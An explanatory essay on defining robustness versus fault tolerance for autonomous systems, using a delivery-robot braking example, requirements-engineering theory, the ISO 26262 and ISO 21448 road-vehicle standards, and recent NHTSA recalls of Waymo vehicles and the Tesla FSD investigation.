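None of this binds anyone yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, a 2026 amending law postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because standards were missing. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one such standard was out, on quality management.

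The standard on robustness is at an early stage. It was once half of a draft called "Accuracy and robustness" (EN 18229-2), on which Serbia's standards institute, ISS, closed comments on 6 January 2026. The drafters have since separated the two subjects. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists robustness as Part 5 of the series, with a start date of 4 August 2026 and no draft. Part 2 now covers transparency, but DIN still lists it under its old title, so anyone who orders the "Accuracy and robustness" draft should check its contents. On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

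Until Part 5 appears, companies have to rely on guidance. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has a guideline with separate sections on resistance to errors and on redundancy and backup plans. Road-vehicle engineers already have two standards, ISO 26262 for faults and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when nothing is broken.

### "The robot is robust"

Suppose the delivery company writes in a bid to a city that "the robot is robust", and the city asks four people to check.

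A control engineer asks what range of conditions the claim covers, and is satisfied when the company shows that the robot stays within 10% of its normal speed with any load up to 15 kilograms and any drag between 10 and 20. A swarm researcher asks how many robots the fleet can lose, and accepts a trial in which the company switched off four of twenty and the other sixteen delivered all the meals. This researcher would find the claim almost meaningless for a single robot.

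A machine-learning researcher would compare the camera software's accuracy on ordinary and altered pictures. If the software recognises the pavement in 97 per cent of clean pictures and 94 per cent of blurred or rainy ones, the researcher may well call it robust.

The auditor looks for documents. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, has a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. The company has a folder of such tests, so the answer is yes.

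All four reviewers can approve the bid without making a mistake by the standards of their own fields, and the robot can still stop every time it turns into a low sun. Their four approvals of the same sentence look like stronger evidence than one approval, although each reviewer checked a different claim. A negative judgment can also be misunderstood. A swarm researcher who hears that the robots are "not robust" may order more of them, although the robots need a different kind of sensor.

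A better claim names the disturbance, its source, its range and the service that remains. For the sun, the company might write: "With the sun 5 to 20 degrees above the horizon and straight ahead, and every part of the robot working, it stays on the pavement and delivers 95 of 100 meals within fifty minutes." For the motor, it might write: "With any one of its four wheel motors dead, on slopes of up to 5 degrees, the robot delivers no more than ten minutes late." The four reviewers could still disagree about whether "robust" or "fault-tolerant" applies, but they would know what to test. An engineer from Toulouse and one who follows the 2004 taxonomy would run the same trial. Naming the source also makes the company state where the system's boundary lies, which a phrase such as "loss of the GPS signal" does not specify.

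This wording works only for disturbances that somebody has thought of. For others, the company can describe the effect on the robot instead of the cause: "Whenever the robot cannot tell pavement from road, for whatever reason, it stops within one metre and calls its operator." A tester can check part of this promise by covering the lens. The promise does not help when the robot makes an error without registering any uncertainty, as may happen in front of clean glass.

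## What a specification must say about the environment and about faults

A company that promises a city its robot will stop in time needs a reason to believe the promise, and part of that reason is always about the street. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, set out what such a reason consists of in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They distinguished three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students, defines briefly:

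- A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants to be true of the world. For the delivery robot, it might be that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle.
- Domain assumptions, D, describe the world as it is whether or not anyone builds the machine. One might be that tyres grip the pavement well.
- A specification, S, describes behaviour that engineers can build directly, such as braking within half a second of an obstacle coming into view.

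D and S together must guarantee R, which logicians write as

D, S ⊢ R.

This means that R holds whenever D is true and the machine behaves as S describes. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde calls such a guarantee a satisfaction argument and adds that the statements must be consistent with one another. Contradictory assumptions would prove any requirement.

S is narrower than what engineers usually call a specification. Jackson describes S as enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. A programmer can work from S alone, but a city needs more than that to judge the robot, because R is about the street. Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" for requirements. The document the company and the city sign therefore has to contain all three kinds of statement.

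The robot could hit a bollard for several reasons. It may no longer meet S because a brake has failed, which is a fault. D may be false because the pavement is slippery, which is an environment change. Or D may be true and the robot may meet S, but the two never guaranteed R, perhaps because someone miscalculated the stopping distance. Avizienis and colleagues would count the miscalculation as a development fault, but a spare part would not correct it.

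R can also be wrong, if the customer needed something else. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, gives developers a check for each possible error: whether the program satisfies S, whether S and D give R, whether they have found all the relevant requirements, and whether they have understood the relevant facts about the world. A team that makes only the first check can build a system that meets its specification and still fails. In Easterbrook's example, a password system works in an office but fails in a care home, where residents share their passwords because they can't remember them.

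Fault tolerance and robustness are also easier to define in these terms. A robot tolerates a fault if R still holds although some part no longer does what S requires. It is robust to an environment change if R still holds although D is false. This is close to the Toulouse division but depends on two sets of written statements. People who disagree about a case can therefore at least look up what the designers assumed.

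### A wet runway and a wrong drawing

In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw after landing in the rain. *Design for Robustness* (2024), a set of Carnegie Mellon University lecture slides, analyses the accident in these terms. The requirement (R) was that reverse thrust, which slows the plane, should be available if and only if the plane was on the ground. The specification (S) made it available if and only if the wheels were turning, because the designers assumed (D) that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is on the ground. On the wet runway the wheels did not turn, and the software overrode the pilot's attempt to use reverse thrust. On this account the software met S, but R failed because D was false.

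Nothing had broken, but the rain may not count as an environment change either, since runways have always been wet sometimes. Van Lamsweerde, who says only that the accident might have happened this way, blames a wrong "domain property", a statement that is supposed to always hold, usually because of a natural law. A domain hypothesis, by contrast, may turn out to be false. His example is that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. Designers who mistake a hypothesis for a law of nature have made an error before the first flight. But if they record it as a hypothesis and accept the risk, it seems fair to call the rain an environment change.

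Some assumptions are about what people will do, and van Lamsweerde calls these expectations. A machine can't enforce them, which can lead to disputes about blame. At a hospital in Panama City in 2000, therapists drew the shapes of shielding blocks on a screen, and software by Multidata Systems calculated the radiation dose. According to Carnegie Mellon University, 21 patients were injured and eight people died. Multidata said that its system had calculated the correct dose for the input it received. In effect, the company claimed that its software had satisfied S but the staff had not done what was expected of them. A hospital could reply that R was about patients, and that it was unwise to make their safety depend on staff drawing every shape correctly.

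Writing D down also makes it harder for a company to escape blame by leaving things out of its specification. If the delivery company leaves grip out of D, then D and S no longer guarantee that the robot stops, and a crash on wet leaves shows that the company's own argument was incomplete. The company can blame the leaves only if it has written "the pavement is not slippery" in D, where a city with long avenues of plane trees can read it and refuse to sign.

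### Braking on dry stone and on wet leaves

Suppose the delivery robot travels at 4 metres per second, sees 5 metres ahead and takes 0.5 seconds to react. It has two brake circuits, each of which brakes two of its four wheels, and its weight rests evenly on all four. If v is its speed, t its reaction time, μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and pavement, and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), its stopping distance on level ground is

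d = vt + v²/(2μg).

If one circuit fails, only half the wheels brake, and the deceleration falls from μg to μg/2. D includes the assumption that μ is at least 0.6, which is reasonable for dry stone, but on wet leaves μ might be 0.2.

| Surface and brakes | Reaction + braking (m) | Total (m) | Stops within 5 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry stone, both circuits | 2.0 + 1.4 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Dry stone, one circuit lost | 2.0 + 2.7 | 4.7 | Yes |
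| Wet leaves, both circuits | 2.0 + 4.1 | 6.1 | No |
| Wet leaves, one circuit lost | 2.0 + 8.2 | 10.2 | No |

The robot tolerates the loss of a brake circuit on dry stone, but on wet leaves it hits the obstacle even when nothing is broken. A third brake circuit would not prevent the collision, because the brakes already use all the grip the tyres have. Slowing down to 3.5 metres per second does help, because the robot can then stop on wet leaves in 4.9 metres. The only drawback is that the robot takes longer to make the trip.

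The same formula shows that at 4 metres per second, the intact robot stops in time wherever friction is at least about 0.28, but with one circuit lost it needs about 0.55. The fault therefore leaves almost no margin. A tester who disconnects a circuit would pass the robot on dry stone but fail it on damp stone with a friction of 0.5, where the intact robot stops in 3.6 metres. A claim that the robot tolerates a brake fault is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the surface.

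The example also shows that D and S can both hold without guaranteeing R. If the designers had set the top speed at 6 metres per second, the robot would need 6.1 metres to stop on dry stone even with perfect brakes, so better maintenance or better weather would not help.

### Robustness as a set of deviations

At 4 metres per second, friction can fall from the assumed 0.6 to about 0.28 before the intact robot violates its requirement. *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang, 2020) defines robustness similarly, as the largest set of deviations from the expected environment under which a machine still guarantees a given property. Engineers can then check whether a particular deviation belongs to that set.

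Their method applies to sequences of separate events rather than to continuous quantities such as friction. They model the machine and its environment as diagrams of states joined by events. Their tool first finds W, the largest set of event sequences from the environment under which the machine keeps the property. It then removes the sequences that the designers already expected, which form the set E. The robustness Δ is what remains:

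Δ = W − E.

One of their examples is a radiotherapy machine similar to the Therac-25, which gave some patients fatal overdoses. The designers expect the operator to choose X-rays or an electron beam, press Enter and fire. Suppose the operator chooses X-rays by mistake, goes back, chooses the electron beam, presses Enter and fires. The machine may still be switching modes, so it can deliver the much stronger X-ray beam without the part that spreads it out. In a redesign, the operator can't fire until the switch is complete. This adds the operator's slip to the design's robustness set, so the designers can see what they gained by comparing the new set with the old one.

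The set of tolerated deviations also depends on the property. Zhang and colleagues compared two network protocols, a naive one that assumes a perfect connection and one that resends each message until it gets an acknowledgement. Their tool found that the naive protocol tolerated four classes of deviations and the other tolerated 107. They had expected the naive protocol to tolerate none, but the property required only that sending and delivering alternate, not that the bit labelling each message arrive unchanged. A vague requirement can therefore make a machine look more robust than it is.

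In Zhang and colleagues' definition, a deviation can come from changed conditions or from a fault in part of the environment. A message may be lost because of interference or because a router has broken, and the deviation is the same for the protocol in both cases. Applying the definition requires drawing a boundary between machine and environment, but not deciding whether the environment is faulty.

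Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) developed the idea further in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, where they represent deviations as extra steps added to the model of the environment. They found that a machine can have several largest sets of tolerated deviations, because it may withstand either of two deviations but not both. The same is true of the delivery robot when it travels at 4 metres per second with both circuits working. Where friction is 0.3, it needs 4.7 metres to stop for a bollard. If someone walks towards it at 1 metre per second on dry stone, the gap between them closes by 4.5 metres before it stops. If they do so where friction is 0.3, the gap closes by 6.6 metres, which is farther than the robot can see.

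Meira-Góes and colleagues also compared models of the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20. Both models are safe when the operator behaves as expected, so an ordinary safety check finds no difference between them. But the Therac-20 tolerates strictly more deviations from that behavior, because its hardware blocks the X-ray beam until the protective part is in place. When the researchers changed the Therac-25's software to ignore the keyboard until that part was in place, the two models became equally robust.

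If a robustness set is too small, engineers need to redesign the machine. Zhang (2024), in *Behavioral Robustness of Software System Designs*, proposes either adding a wrapper that restricts what the machine may do or weakening the specification, while keeping as much of the existing function as possible. A speed cap on wet days would be a wrapper, because it limits the speed the robot's navigation software can command without changing the software. For quantities that vary continuously, *A framework to measure the robustness of programs in the unpredictable environment* (2021) offers numerical measures instead, one of which can express how far a signal overshoots its target and how long it takes to settle.

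Researchers have since applied the same mathematics to faults inside the system. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, studied a tiny factory cell with one machine and a buffer that holds one part. Even this cell has 2¹⁰¹ (more than 10³⁰) possible sets of deviations, most of which are physically impossible. They used a language model, GPT-5.2, to list the realistic component faults, and it listed 18. An ordinary algorithm then checked every combination of the 18 and found that the cell's controller could withstand 15 of them together. It could not withstand a failed unloading, for example, because the part stays in the buffer, the controller proceeds as if it had gone, and the next part makes the buffer overflow.

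This supports the view that one property covers both environment changes and faults, at least in the calculation. But the guarantee applies only to deviations on the list. If the language model omitted a nineteenth realistic fault, the algorithm did not check it.

### Six entries

The braking example suggests what the signed document should contain. The figures below are for the same hypothetical robot.

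| Entry | What it could say for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Tyres, brakes, camera and on-board software are inside; the pavement, pedestrians and remote operator are outside |
| Required service | It stops before touching any stationary obstacle in its path |
| Operating limits | Level pavement; up to 4 m/s where friction is at least 0.6, and up to 3.5 m/s where it is between 0.2 and 0.6 |
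| Behaviour outside the limits | It pulls over, stops and calls the operator |
| Fault hypothesis | At most one brake circuit is lost at a time, and a lost circuit applies no force |
| Combined cases | With one circuit lost and friction between 0.2 and 0.6, up to 2.6 m/s |

The boundary matters even for grip, because friction depends on both the tyre and the pavement. A bald tyre on damp stone and a new tyre on wet leaves might both give a friction coefficient of 0.2. The tyres are inside the boundary, so the bald tyre is a fault, and S should include a minimum tread depth. The operating limits, or operational design domain, then cover the pavement.

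A fault hypothesis states which parts may fail, in what way and how many at once. Designers often forget to state how the parts may fail. The slides from Carnegie Mellon University describe HAZOP, a method that applies guide words such as "no", "less", "late" and "reverse" to what a component should do. For the robot's brakes, "less" includes a lost circuit, which the robot tolerates on dry stone. "Late" might mean that both circuits work but start one second late. The robot then travels another 4 metres and needs 7.4 metres to stop on the same stone. This delay is therefore worse than losing half the brakes, and a hypothesis that mentions only "a brake fault" would let the designers test only the milder case.

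Not every fault in the hypothesis needs its own recovery software. Mediouni, Dragomir and colleagues, who worked on a prototype planetary rover, argue in *Quantitative Risk Assessment in the Design of Resilient Systems* (2018) that designers should build detection and recovery only for faults that make the system violate a requirement. Too many diagnostic components can slow the system down. By this rule, the delivery robot needs no recovery from a lost brake circuit on dry stone, though it should still report the loss, because losing another circuit would leave it without brakes. Mediouni and colleagues add that relaxing an assumption about the environment can introduce new risks. If the company lets the robot travel at full speed on damp stone with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the robot will need a way to recover from a lost circuit there. The people who write the operating limits therefore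 have to work with those who write the fault hypothesis.

With these entries, the company can replace a sentence such as "the robot shall be robust to failures", which gives a tester nothing to test. The lecture slides include a similar sample requirement, that an autonomous vehicle must operate even in severe weather. Numbers alone do not always fix the problem. Another sample requires Amazon to respond within 100 milliseconds even with more than 2 million simultaneous customers, but it sets no upper limit on the number of customers, so no test could show that Amazon meets it. For the robot, two requirements could replace the vague one:

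1. With either brake circuit disconnected, on level pavement with friction of at least 0.6, the robot stops from 4 m/s within 5 metres.
2. With every part working, on level pavement with friction between 0.2 and 0.6, the robot travels no faster than 3.5 m/s and stops within 5 metres.

A tester can check the first by disabling one circuit and running the robot on a dry yard, and the second by spreading wet leaves on the yard and measuring the friction. The robot could pass both tests and still be dangerous when a circuit fails on wet leaves, because it then needs 8.0 metres to stop from 3.5 metres per second. From 2.6 metres per second it needs 4.7 metres. The company could instead exclude the combination in writing, on the grounds that circuits seldom fail and leaves fall for only a few weeks. That would be reasonable only if wet weather doesn't also make the circuits more likely to fail.

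### Situations that nobody listed

One objection is that the street will produce situations that are not in any of the six entries. Fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes, have a similar limit. According to the lecture slides, a complete tree is generally impossible because the people who draw it will probably have missed some events.

However, a specification can cover such situations by describing their effect on the robot. The promise to stop whenever the robot cannot tell pavement from road does this. So does a rule for friction below 0.6, which covers wet leaves, frost, spilled cooking oil and confetti, whether or not the designers thought of them. The robot then needs a monitor that measures grip, for instance by braking gently every few metres and checking how much it slows. The specification also has to state how soon the monitor must respond, because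 a robot that discovers the leaves only during an emergency stop at 4 metres per second already needs 6.1 metres to come to rest.

In an example from Carnegie Mellon University slides, a neural network steers a vehicle and does not adjust for a slippery patch of road. A simpler program, the checker, detects that the vehicle is leaving its lane and overrides the network with a safe steering command. The checker needs only the vehicle's position in the lane, so it can work without information about the slippery patch. If the delivery robot had no reliable way to measure grip, the company could limit it to 2.6 metres per second everywhere. The robot would be about a third slower, but it would stop in time in all four situations in the braking table.

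This reply works only for quantities that somebody thought to monitor. Kang (2023), in *Reasoning about the Robustness of Protocols*, asks how we know which assumptions we are making. Writing out the argument helps, because reaction time, friction and viewing distance all have to appear in the calculation. But the formula for stopping distance assumes level ground, and someone could easily use it without noticing that. On a 5-degree downhill slope covered in wet leaves, an intact robot that kept to its speed limit of 3.5 metres per second would need 7.3 metres to stop, and a monitor that measured only friction would not detect the problem.

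Engineers can search for such assumptions systematically using obstacle analysis, a method van Lamsweerde describes. They negate a statement they rely on and work out what could make the negation true. In his example, a car releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. The negation is that the engine speeds up although nobody has pressed the accelerator. Air conditioning can cause this, so on a hot day the car could release its handbrake while the driver was still waiting to leave. Engineers can find this problem before the car is built, but only if someone on the team knows that air conditioning can speed up the engine.

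The fallback "stops and calls the operator" also depends on the assumptions that the robot is safe where it stops and that the operator will act in time. Neither was true of the robot that stalled on the railway line in Miami. The hardware failure had already stopped it, so a rule to stop would have changed nothing. The company could add a rule that the robot never crosses a railway line, but it would lose the customers on the other side.

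## How road-vehicle safety standards divide the two

Car makers also have to show that their vehicles will stop in time, and two international standards divide that work. ISO 26262 (current edition 2018) covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known to engineers as SOTIF, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Both standards apply only to series-production road vehicles, so they don't cover a pavement robot, but it and a driverless car face the same two kinds of hazard.

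According to ISO, ISO 26262 assumes that a vehicle's intended function is safe and deals with faults that make the vehicle deviate from it. An automatic brake that works exactly as designed, but whose design is dangerous in fog, does not deviate from its intended function. The industry needed a second standard for such cases, and the British standards body BSI describes its subject as "hazardous behavior in the absence of faults".

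### Insufficiencies and what triggers them

The central term in ISO 21448 is "functional insufficiency", and ISO (2022) defines two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is a system that can't handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as a sensor's short range. Either kind does harm only when a specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it and sets off the hazardous reaction.

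In another of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, perhaps the angle of the sign.

An insufficiency is a weakness inside the system, and a trigger is something outside that exposes it. Vulnerability and external fault are related in much the same way in the 2004 taxonomy, but ISO calls neither the insufficiency nor the trigger a fault. Fog, which was hard to place in the taxonomy, is a triggering condition under ISO's terms.

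ISO also treats a weakness such as a short sensor range as only a "potential" insufficiency until someone establishes that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. The goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, not of all risk. A car that would crash only in very unusual conditions, such as in a crowd wearing mirrored costumes, could therefore still be safe enough.

Engineers sort driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they know of a scenario and whether it is hazardous:

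| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: a pedestrian on a dry crossing at noon | Area 4: an odd road colour that makes no difference to the car |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: heavy rain that shortens a sensor's range | Area 3: steam from a street vent that a sensor reports as a wall |

The steam moves from Area 3 to Area 2 when somebody drives past such a vent and notices what happens, and to Area 1 once a redesign has dealt with it. The draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), has separate chapters on evaluating Area 2 and Area 3. Area 3 needs its own chapter because a team can only search for unknown hazards and estimate the remaining risk.

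### One lidar, two processes

Suppose a driverless car depends on a lidar to detect pedestrians at night. A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes.

Suppose the circuit that fires the laser fails. The sensor then receives no echoes, which is dangerous if the software takes their absence to mean an empty road. ISO 26262 covers this case. Engineers start from the vehicle-level hazard, a car that doesn't brake for a pedestrian, and rate how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in such situations and whether anyone could still control it. Here all three ratings are likely to be the worst possible, which would put the hazard at level D, the strictest of the four levels, A to D.

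For level D, ISO 26262 offers numerical targets. Random hardware failures should violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. The design should also protect against at least 99 per cent of the relevant hardware failure rate for faults that would be dangerous on their own, and at least 90 per cent for hidden faults that would be dangerous only in combination with another. For level B, the targets are 10⁻⁷ per hour, 90 per cent and 60 per cent.

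Whether the lidar meets its target depends largely on diagnostic coverage, the share of a part's failure rate that its checks catch. If the laser circuit fails at a rate λ and its checks have coverage c, the rate of undetected failures is

λ(1 − c).

Suppose λ is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in two million hours. With 90 per cent coverage, the undetected rate is 5 × 10⁻⁸, five times the level D limit. With 99 per cent coverage, it is 5 × 10⁻⁹, half the limit, but that limit applies to all the hardware behind that safety goal combined. The checks must also be fast, because at 50 kilometres per hour the car covers almost 14 metres a second. Engineers can test them by disconnecting the circuit.

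On another evening the lidar is working properly but the rain is very heavy. Raindrops scatter some of the light, which weakens the echo from a pedestrian in a dark coat. Suppose the lidar detects this pedestrian at 60 metres in dry air but only at 30 metres in the rain. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.5 on the wet road, the stopping-distance formula used for the delivery robot gives 26.6 metres at 50 kilometres per hour and 36.6 metres at 60. The car therefore stops in time at 50 but hits the pedestrian at 60. Better self-tests would not prevent the collision, because the lidar would pass them all.

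ISO 21448 covers this case. The rain is the triggering condition, and the shortened range is the performance insufficiency. The engineers could add a radar, or they could restrict the function by limiting the car to 50 kilometres per hour in heavy rain. ISO also lists handing over authority among the possible measures, but a driverless car has no driver to take over.

The two standards also set targets differently. ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion, which expresses how much risk is tolerable, and validation targets, which are values that help show that the car meets the criterion. ISO 26262 gives numbers, but ISO's examples for ISO 21448 use placeholders, such as one accident per "X km" or no hazardous behaviour during a "Y hour endurance run". The car maker has to choose X and Y and defend the choice.

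Suppose the maker accepts one collision of this kind per million hours of driving in heavy rain, and wants to demonstrate it by driving. If collisions really occurred at that rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours would be

e^(−T/1,000,000).

For this chance to fall to 5 per cent, T must be about 3 million hours. A hundred cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years of uninterrupted heavy rain. Hardware engineers avoid this problem by adding up failure rates measured on large numbers of similar parts, but nobody has comparable statistics for how a new car behaves in the rain.

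Engineers therefore rely heavily on selected scenarios, many of them simulated. ASAM, which develops standards for vehicle testing, describes the usual order in *Automotive Industry Insights*. Engineers first analyse use cases to find the critical triggering conditions, then run scenario-based tests to help estimate the remaining risk. For example, combining six rain intensities, eight speeds, five kinds of clothing and four crossing angles gives 960 scenarios. A car that passes them all could still fail in the spray behind a lorry if nobody included spray in the tests.

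| | Dead laser circuit | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
| Analysis | Which parts can fail, how, and how often | Which conditions expose a limit of the design |
| Evidence | Failure-rate data, deliberately injected faults | Road tests, simulated scenarios, monitoring in the field |
| Target | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour and at least 99 per cent coverage, at level D | Values the maker derives from an acceptable risk |
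| Response on the road | Safe state | Minimal risk condition |

The two terms in the last row describe similar states. A minimal risk condition is a vehicle state that reduces risk when the car can't finish its trip, and ISO calls it the analogue of the safe state in ISO 26262. In both cases the car probably stops at the side of the road.

### Ice, wear and a missed umbrella

Dirt on a lens is as hard to classify for cars as it was for robots. ISO gives a sensor "blocked by ice" as an example of a condition that can lead to hazardous behaviour and requires a response, but the definition this example illustrates covers responses to both failures and insufficiencies. ISO's table of hazard causes also lists weather under both standards.

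A workable rule for classifying a dirty sensor is to check whether the cleaning equipment its designers provided has failed. If mud stays on the lens because the washer's pump is dead, the car has a fault, and the standard for faults applies. If the designers fitted no washer, or one too weak for thick mud, the car has an insufficiency, which the other standard covers.

An ageing part can move from one standard to the other. Suppose the laser in a car's lidar has dimmed over the years but is still within its permitted tolerance. In heavy rain the lidar now detects a pedestrian at 25 metres, but the car needs 26.6 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour. Nothing is broken, but the car's speed limit is no longer safe because engineers calculated it for a new laser. Once the laser dims below its tolerance, the same wear counts as a hardware fault.

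UL Solutions (2024), a safety-certification company, notes that the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly discuss safety mechanisms for predictive maintenance. Such mechanisms would detect a degrading part and estimate its remaining life. The company lists them among the topics for the next edition.

Neural networks raise the most difficult case. Suppose a network fails to recognise a pedestrian under a large umbrella. ISO 26262 defines a systematic fault as one that shows itself deterministically and that only changes to the design or the development process can prevent. The failure to recognise the pedestrian seems to qualify, since the same network will normally miss the same image every time, and the remedy is to train it differently. ISO concedes that one "could interpret" functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different measures.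 The published table of hazard causes assigns "functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to ISO 21448, in a row that was not in the 2021 draft.

There is a good practical argument for this division. Reviewers could find a programmer's mistake in the code, such as swapping the red and blue channels of the camera image while installing the network, but they would not find a shortage of umbrellas in the training images, because the code would be correct.

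But some cases fall between a fault and an insufficiency. Suppose a worker labelled people under umbrellas as parasols, and the network learned those labels. The mislabelling is a human mistake during development, like a bug, but it makes the network inaccurate, as a shortage of training pictures would. The wording of the requirement also matters, as it did for the delivery robot in the low sun. A network that misses one pedestrian arguably has a fault if it must detect every pedestrian, but perhaps only an insufficiency if it must detect 99.9 per cent of them.

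### Attempts to join the two

Newer documents handle such cases by covering both sides. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers risks from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. A team can use it for the missed umbrella without first deciding whether the network has a fault. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and validating whole automated driving systems, mainly those that don't need a driver's constant supervision.

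UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an autonomous product is acceptably safe. The argument must cover both faults and the product's surroundings, but UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving performance. A company using it can still analyze faults, such as a dead circuit, separately from conditions such as rain, as long as both analyses support the same conclusion.

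Some researchers want to combine the two analyses using STPA, a method developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT. Engineers start from a controller's commands and look for contexts in which each command would be unsafe. "Continue at 60 kilometres per hour" is unsafe when a pedestrian is ahead, whether the lidar is dead or its range is short. The engineers look for causes only afterwards, so one analysis can identify both kinds. In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262* (2017), which ISO 21448 lists in its bibliography, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues proposed using the method to extend ISO 26262's hazard analysis to hazards without failures. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448 also has an annex on STPA. Even with a shared analysis, the team would still need separate targets, with a failure rate for the laser circuit and a validation target for the rain.

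The boundary may also move when ISO 26262 changes. UL Solutions expects the third edition to adapt the part on software to machine learning, with guidance on handling training data, and to align with ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083. Training data would then fall partly under the standard for faults. According to the consultancy Omnex (2026), a second draft is due in late 2026 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. The part that defines terms such as "fault", ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2026), was still a working draft in March. The BSI catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) lists ISO 21448 as under review too.

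### Recalls with no broken part

American law doesn't make this division. The federal vehicle safety statute defines a defect to include any defect in "performance, construction, a component, or material", so a vehicle can be defective because of how it performs, even if every part works as built. Several recent cases from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, involve defects of this kind. NHTSA doesn't sort these cases by the ISO standards in its documents, but most of the cases fit ISO 21448 quite well.

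On 20 April 2026 an empty driverless taxi belonging to Waymo came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads. It covers 3,791 driving systems and puts the share with the defect at 100 per cent. Every car had the same software, whereas in a recall for a badly made part the share can be much lower, because only some copies may be bad.

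The sensors had worked, and the weakness was in how the car responded. Under ISO 21448 this looks like an insufficiency of specification, although the cause field in the recall report is blank. Waymo's first remedy was what ISO calls a functional restriction. On the day of the incident, the company changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall in May, it said the final remedy was still under development.

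Other Waymo recalls also concerned decisions rather than broken parts. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a December 2025 recall of cars that could stop for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 driving systems that might enter motorway construction zones at speed, and NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists the component as software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons. Either the car failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first is a problem of perception and the second of judgment, so an engineer would need different tests for each. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that in November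 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed motorway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to sense the road. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of FSD to an engineering analysis, the step that typically precedes a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact.

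NHTSA has not yet concluded that there is a defect. It alleges the failure of a second function, which should detect when the cameras' view is degraded and alert the driver. This is a narrower defect than poor vision in glare. ISO would probably call this a multiple-point functional insufficiency, in which one element's weakness is hazardous only in combination with another's. If the monitor had worked, the driver might have braked even though glare had impaired the cameras. Tesla started work on an improved monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

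In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* for the distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The lidar example needed the same figures for rain. The letter also limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, so ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because the car has wipers and headlights. Like the test for mud on a lens, this definition depends on the car's equipment.

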